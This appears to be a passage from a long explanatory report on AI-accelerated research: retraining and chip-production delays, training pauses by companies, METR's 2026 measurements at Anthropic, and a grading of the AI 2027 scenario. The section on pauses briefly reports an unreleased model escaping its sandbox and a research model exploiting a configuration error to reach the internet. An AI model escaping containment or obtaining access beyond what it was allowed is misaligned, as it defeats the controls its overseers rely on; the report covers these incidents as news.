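A company can improve an existing model with better prompts, better scaffolding or short rounds of further training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such improvement often raised performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as about a hundredfold increase would. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think a company could introduce and test some of these improvements in a day. They also expect returns to diminish, after which training time would again limit the pace of progress.

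A company can use more efficient algorithms to shorten its training runs instead of training a more capable model. Eth and Davidson imagine a 30-fold gain in efficiency when runs take two months. The company could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. They point out that companies choose how long a run lasts, based on the price of chips and the value of finishing early. If progress were very fast, a model that took months to train could be out of date before it was ready, so companies would prefer shorter runs.

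Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it, though they accept that all the workarounds might fail. Ord agrees that shorter training runs could speed up the loop, but he expects a limit to how short they can get.

Forethought's research note estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of software to shorten them. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where the pace doubles with every doubling of software, the company would need two doublings instead of one, so retraining causes the largest proportional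 delay in the most explosive forecasts.

The note also includes a simple simulation with much larger delays. It starts when AI has just automated research and software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before the modelled level of software becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
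|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay depends on how suddenly automation arrives. The 20 per cent figure assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs as research sped up, whereas the simulation starts with research at ten times its present speed and training runs still long. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

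Some of the slowdown in the table may instead come from having less compute for research. With retraining, the simulated company uses half its compute for research and half for training, while the company without retraining uses all of it for research. The simulated company also trains its AI continuously, with no minimum generation time, so software still reaches infinity. Ord's argument would rule this out if generations had a minimum length.

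When Forethought added retraining to its main model, the results barely changed:

| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% |

The adjustment works in both directions, so it does not lower the chance of very rapid progress. When progress speeds up, the company uses some of its gains to shorten training, which makes the speed-up gentler. When progress slows down, the company can let training runs get longer again and use those gains for capability, which makes the slowdown gentler too.

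The extra doubling also makes little difference because the model accelerates so gradually. Forethought's rough median estimate is that the pace doubles after five software doublings, but its median inputs imply about 20 if r stays at 1.2. Adding one doubling to those 20 would lengthen the process by 5 per cent. In the median simulation, the pace rises only from 8 to about 10.7 times its old level, so training runs would have to get about a quarter shorter to keep up.

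The assumed length of training runs on the first day matters more. Forethought says its estimate of the initial speed-up already accounts for training time, but the estimate rests largely on surveys and a formula for labour and compute. If the people surveyed did not think carefully about training time, the initial multiplier of 8 could be too high, and the retraining variant would not correct it.

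Training is the main delay within the software loop, but some data also takes time to produce. Davidson and colleagues expect the longest software delays to come from data that requires physical experiments and from algorithms that have to suit new hardware. According to Forethought's work on data, AI companies now draw on text, demonstrations and software made by people, but no such supply exists above human level, so more capable systems would have to create better data from scratch.

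### Chips and factories

A forecast based only on software leaves out the slower loops through chip design and chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare all three:

| Loop | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Months to introduce new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
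| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

On these estimates, which they describe as very rough, the loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays. This makes sense for production. Twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many robots and factories, whereas twice as much software research may not double the quality of software. But the robots would still need time to build each factory.

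Designing a better chip does not immediately give a company much more compute. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. A company could get enough new chips for its largest training runs sooner by devoting a bigger share of them to those runs. Improvements to chipmaking machines take longer, because suppliers have to build the new machines and install them in factories first.

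Leaving out these loops makes little difference to a forecast for the first few months after full automation, since few AI-designed chips could arrive in that time. Over several years, it could make a large difference. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software progress slows after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and chips later restart progress. A software-only forecast would show only the slowdown. They say strategists have paid relatively little attention to scenarios in which highly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

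These delays could get shorter. AI that had improved rapidly through software might find faster ways to build factories or bring new chips into production. Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double in about a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. They present this as a theoretical limit rather than a forecast, and their only support for it in chip production is that populations of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days. This shows that matter can be organised quickly into something that computes, but not that factories could make general-purpose chips as quickly.

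### Pauses that people choose

Even if research and training were very fast, people might stop to check what the AI systems had done. Forethought's simulations include no such pauses, and Davidson and colleagues do not account for regulation or conflict when they estimate the chances of acceleration. Leaving these out helps isolate what the technology could do, but it makes the resulting dates too early if people do slow progress.

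AI companies paused training several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI must have resumed by September, because it then stopped training its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

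Anthropic's pause was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its safeguards. The pause was still in force in early December, and Amodei said the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

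A pause of a given length holds up more progress when research is faster. An 11-day pause holds up about 3 per cent of a year's research at human speed, but about three years' worth of human-only research at a multiplier of 100. In Forethought's median simulation, software takes about 11 days to double for the first time after full automation, so a pause like OpenAI's would double that time.

The effect depends on whether pauses follow the calendar or come after a set amount of progress. A six-week pause every calendar year would take up about 12 per cent of the time at any research speed. If the pause instead came after each year's worth of progress at the human-only rate, a multiplier of 10 would mean about five weeks of research followed by six weeks of waiting. The effective multiplier would then fall to about 4.6.

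Pauses may well come more often as progress speeds up. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. If each assessment took a month, it would add a month to every generation unless AI could speed up the assessments too.

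Pauses do not necessarily stop all progress, however. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and that Amodei expected these to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens of engineers who had already moved. Adding six weeks to a forecast could therefore overstate the delay, because some research continued, or understate it, because other work lost staff.

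People might also limit the speed of progress rather than stop it. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could commit not to let software progress exceed, for example, five times its recent pace unless they had specific protections in place. They also imagine people imposing restrictions when AI seems to be moving too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress could then stay close to a steady exponential even if the technology would allow it to accelerate.

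A voluntary pause delays only the company that adopts it, so a forecast for the whole field should include the full delay only if the other leading companies also stop. Amodei argues that only legislation can make sure every company complies.

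## What do measurements from 2025 and 2026 show?

By October 2026, AI help had probably pushed progress at at least one company above the human baseline. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

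Some other published figures are much larger, but they measure different things. AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Research can also speed up without AI systems improving any faster, if each improvement takes more work than the last. Only the speed of improvement can be compared with the progress multiplier that forecasters use.

### More code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure counts lines that go into production. Company leaders put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated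 some of the remaining lines.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But if the company would never have assigned anyone to it, the fixes did not advance its progress by four years. People also have to check what Claude writes, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

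### Faster research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, using Epoch AI's automation scale, on which level 5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. At level 3, AI may do large parts of a task, but under close human direction. None of the work had reached level 5.

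Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, so they are a company's assessment of its own work. They measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research goes. By Amdahl's law, if the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up some of the other work, or smaller, if supervision takes a lot of time.

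Employees report much larger gains. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

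Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold increase in research labour would make software progress only about 2.3 times as fast, using Ho and Whitfill's exponent of about one-third for labour. With Forethought's exponent of one-half, it would be 3.5 times as fast.

Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problems of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

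In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

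Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.5, the company's best model five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in five, and Mythos Preview matched that 20 per cent on the rest, it would have the better idea about 29 per cent of the time overall, which would make it useful as an adviser but worse than the researcher at making the decisions.

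### The NanoGPT comparison

METR has directly compared the cost of human and AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 recorded improvements.

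METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of human work for every 1 per cent of speed-up, mostly spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

Six AI models then worked alone on a version that people had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000 on compute and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At the human rate of progress per dollar, $10,000 would produce a gain of about 4 per cent.

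METR defines an AI system's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the system and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system achieves more for the same money. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. AI working alone had therefore contributed very little.

METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the two cost figures are hard to reconcile. The total speed-up of 33 times equals about 350 successive gains of 1 per cent, so $250,000 would average about $700 per gain. The higher figure may describe only the harder, more recent gains. If people could still gain 1 per cent for $700, the AI systems would compare even less favourably.

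This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, but the two tests started from very different code. Anthropic's code leaves plenty of room for improvement, while the NanoGPT contestants had already found most of the obvious changes. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the AI systems' ideas could in principle go into the project, but considered most of them unoriginal adjustments of settings. AI systems may therefore be excellent at applying known methods to neglected code and still add little where experts have worked hard, and frontier research involves both kinds of work.

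METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later. It also tested AI systems only on their own, but researchers usually work with them. A person who knows when to use an AI system could do better than either alone, though METR's earlier work shows that people with AI sometimes do worse than people without it. Measuring the gain from using AI would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without it.

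### How long AI can work alone

Naam bases part of his scepticism on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. July's result was similar to the seven-month average.

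Standard tests suggest much longer times. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam converts OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and gets about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Four hours is 16 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's records. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

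His evidence is strong against the claim that AI can already do research by itself, but weaker against the claim that it speeds research up. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, but only thirty minutes with an AI system, ten for the system's work and twenty for the person to correct its mistakes. Under OpenAI's measure, the system has failed to work alone, even though the task takes an eighth of the original time. METR's account of Anthropic is similar. Staff told its investigators that AI mostly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary.

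### Faster improvement

Public measures show that AI has improved quickly since 2024, but they give little sign of a further acceleration in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists this lack of evidence among Naam's main arguments.

*When AI builds itself* presents the time horizon as evidence that progress is accelerating, because it now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. This may be the same change that Epoch AI found in its index, which sped up in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Naam mentions Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The horizon would then double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15. If both measures recorded the same increase in pace, it happened around 2024, before coding tools were useful enough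 to cause it.

Anthropic's own examples do not show a further acceleration either. Its best model could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown.

The time horizon also became less useful while AI help was growing. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. METR could not use its existing tasks to detect any acceleration beyond that point.

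From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers investigating Anthropic had access to information that outsiders normally lack: training records, compute data, interviews with staff and scores for unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, this amounts to as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

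Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's own estimates had risen as it added newer models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Adding a few models can move the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so it is sensitive to small changes in the sample.

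METR acknowledged several other limitations, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the broader improvement. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been a fifth faster, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But automating more research tasks could make future progress faster than the estimate implies.

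Readers also have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

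The speed-up covers gains from compute as well as software, so it understates the change in software alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Forethought assumes that compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress. On that assumption, software progress had to become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast while compute kept its old pace. If AI caused 80 per cent of that acceleration, AI alone would have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. METR's wider range for the total speed-up, 1.3 to 3, would put AI's effect on software progress between 1.5 and 4.2 times.

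This is the closest thing to a measured progress multiplier so far. Researchers already had some AI help in the baseline period, so the multiplier against humans alone could be slightly higher. The result also depends on the equal split between compute and software being right for Anthropic, which nobody outside the company can check.

The acceleration surprised many forecasters. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts could still prove right, since they concern a tripling across the field and the doubling was at one company.

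There is less evidence about other companies. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models. Neither statement includes a figure for the speedup.

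METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI could double the speed of research without causing it to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether the acceleration would sustain itself, which in their model requires the product of three terms to exceed 1. They had figures for two of the terms and calculated how large the third would have to be.

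1. For the return to research, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
2. The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5 index points for each unit on the natural logarithmic scale, the same slope as 15 points for a tenfold gain.
3. The missing term is how much research effort rises with each index point. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be at least 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15 per cent.

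Acceleration at Anthropic would therefore sustain itself if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Sonnet came out, and they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic later reported from a survey. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

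The two sides of this comparison don't match perfectly, because the people surveyed were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The other inputs are larger sources of uncertainty. The table changes one input at a time, using figures from elsewhere in this debate. Every row except the first is a calculation.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Published calibration | 15% | 9% |
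| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year (Ho's best guess) | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale) | 18% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The second row reverses the conclusion, because if algorithmic efficiency really grew tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. The fourth row uses the upper end of the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey. The last row reflects Cunningham and colleagues' own point that research needs more than labour, so a fourfold gain in people's output raises total research effort by less than fourfold.

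The average gain of 9 per cent per point may also understate the current gain, which matters most and which nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because better models help with more of the work. If it had risen steadily from zero over the 16 points, the gain from the last point would have been about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

In the later polls, reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. This would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the October model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Anthropic's models were improving by perhaps 30 points a year, so they would gain 4.5 points in less than two months, and the polls were a few months apart. The reported doubling therefore probably falls short of the threshold, even if people judged their own productivity correctly.

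In a METR research note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration may help explain why Naam is so much more sceptical. With the published inputs, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so the feedback would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. If labour makes up only a third of research effort and AI raises its productivity two- to fourfold, the product is between 0.09 and 0.19, and the feedback would have to be roughly five to eleven times as strong, close to Naam's own estimate of five to ten times. His position therefore allows for AI being useful in research, and requires only that individual productivity has a limited effect on research as a whole.

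A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress. With a product of 0.56, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.31, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent. As long as companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, the pace of software improvement would level off at about 2.3 times what it would be without the feedback. With a product of 0.19, it would level off at about 1.2 times.

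METR's finding implies that AI made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, which fits the stronger loop better. But some of that speed-up may be a one-off gain from running far more AI workers, not only better ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, a rate no company can sustain. If Anthropic made a similar change, part of its acceleration came from that expansion.

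Luis Garicano and Alex Imas give another reason to expect the speed-up to fade. Noahpinion reports that they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress now requires more research spending. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions about AI progress. In early 2026, its authors judged that AI had progressed about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. Their grade for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up its own development, was only 17 per cent.

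Kokotajlo explained the low grade in comments on an article at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. He said that he and Lifland had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began in April 2025, and that uplift had then grown at roughly the expected rate from that lower starting point.

Invented numbers show how this could produce 17 per cent. Suppose the forecast was that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, but it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.25. The actual rise was 0.25, about 83 per cent of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the forecast's starting point of 1.2, however, the rise was only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the prediction. Most of the forecasters' error was in the level of uplift rather than the trend. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade compares one educated guess with another.

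| Measure | *AI 2027* | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding task at 80% success | About 11 hours by July 2026 | About 3 hours for Mythos Preview; about 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra if converted from index scores |
| Progress multiplier | 5 in March 2027 | About 2.4 at Anthropic in October 2026 (arithmetic from METR's estimate) |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | – | Ahead of the forecast, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland |
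| Valuation of the leading company | About $1 trillion in April 2026 | Close to the forecast, according to Lifland |

Kokotajlo thinks revenue deserves particular weight because it reflects what AI can do for customers. Revenue is weaker evidence about research, since a company can earn more by selling the same abilities to more people.

METR's report made the scenario's predictions about uplift look more accurate. thezvi considers a twofold speed-up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But to reach the forecast's multiplier of 5 by March 2027, Anthropic's software progress would have to double in speed again within about five months.

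The scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder, requires speed as well as large numbers of AI workers. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, which matches the number of copies in the milestone's definition. But none of Anthropic's published measurements shows that its agents have the required thirtyfold speed advantage across all coding work.

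Forecasters still responded strongly to METR's findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that AI Futures Project revised its timelines again. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half, and presents AI Futures Project as more confident than he is. *AI 2027* had given July 2027 as its median date.

These events test the scenario's account of the period before full automation much more than its prediction that superintelligence would follow within about a year. The Second Thoughts article argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress make similar predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland partly disagrees. He expects plenty of evidence to favour one view or the other before then, but worries that people will not change their minds because none of it will be conclusive.
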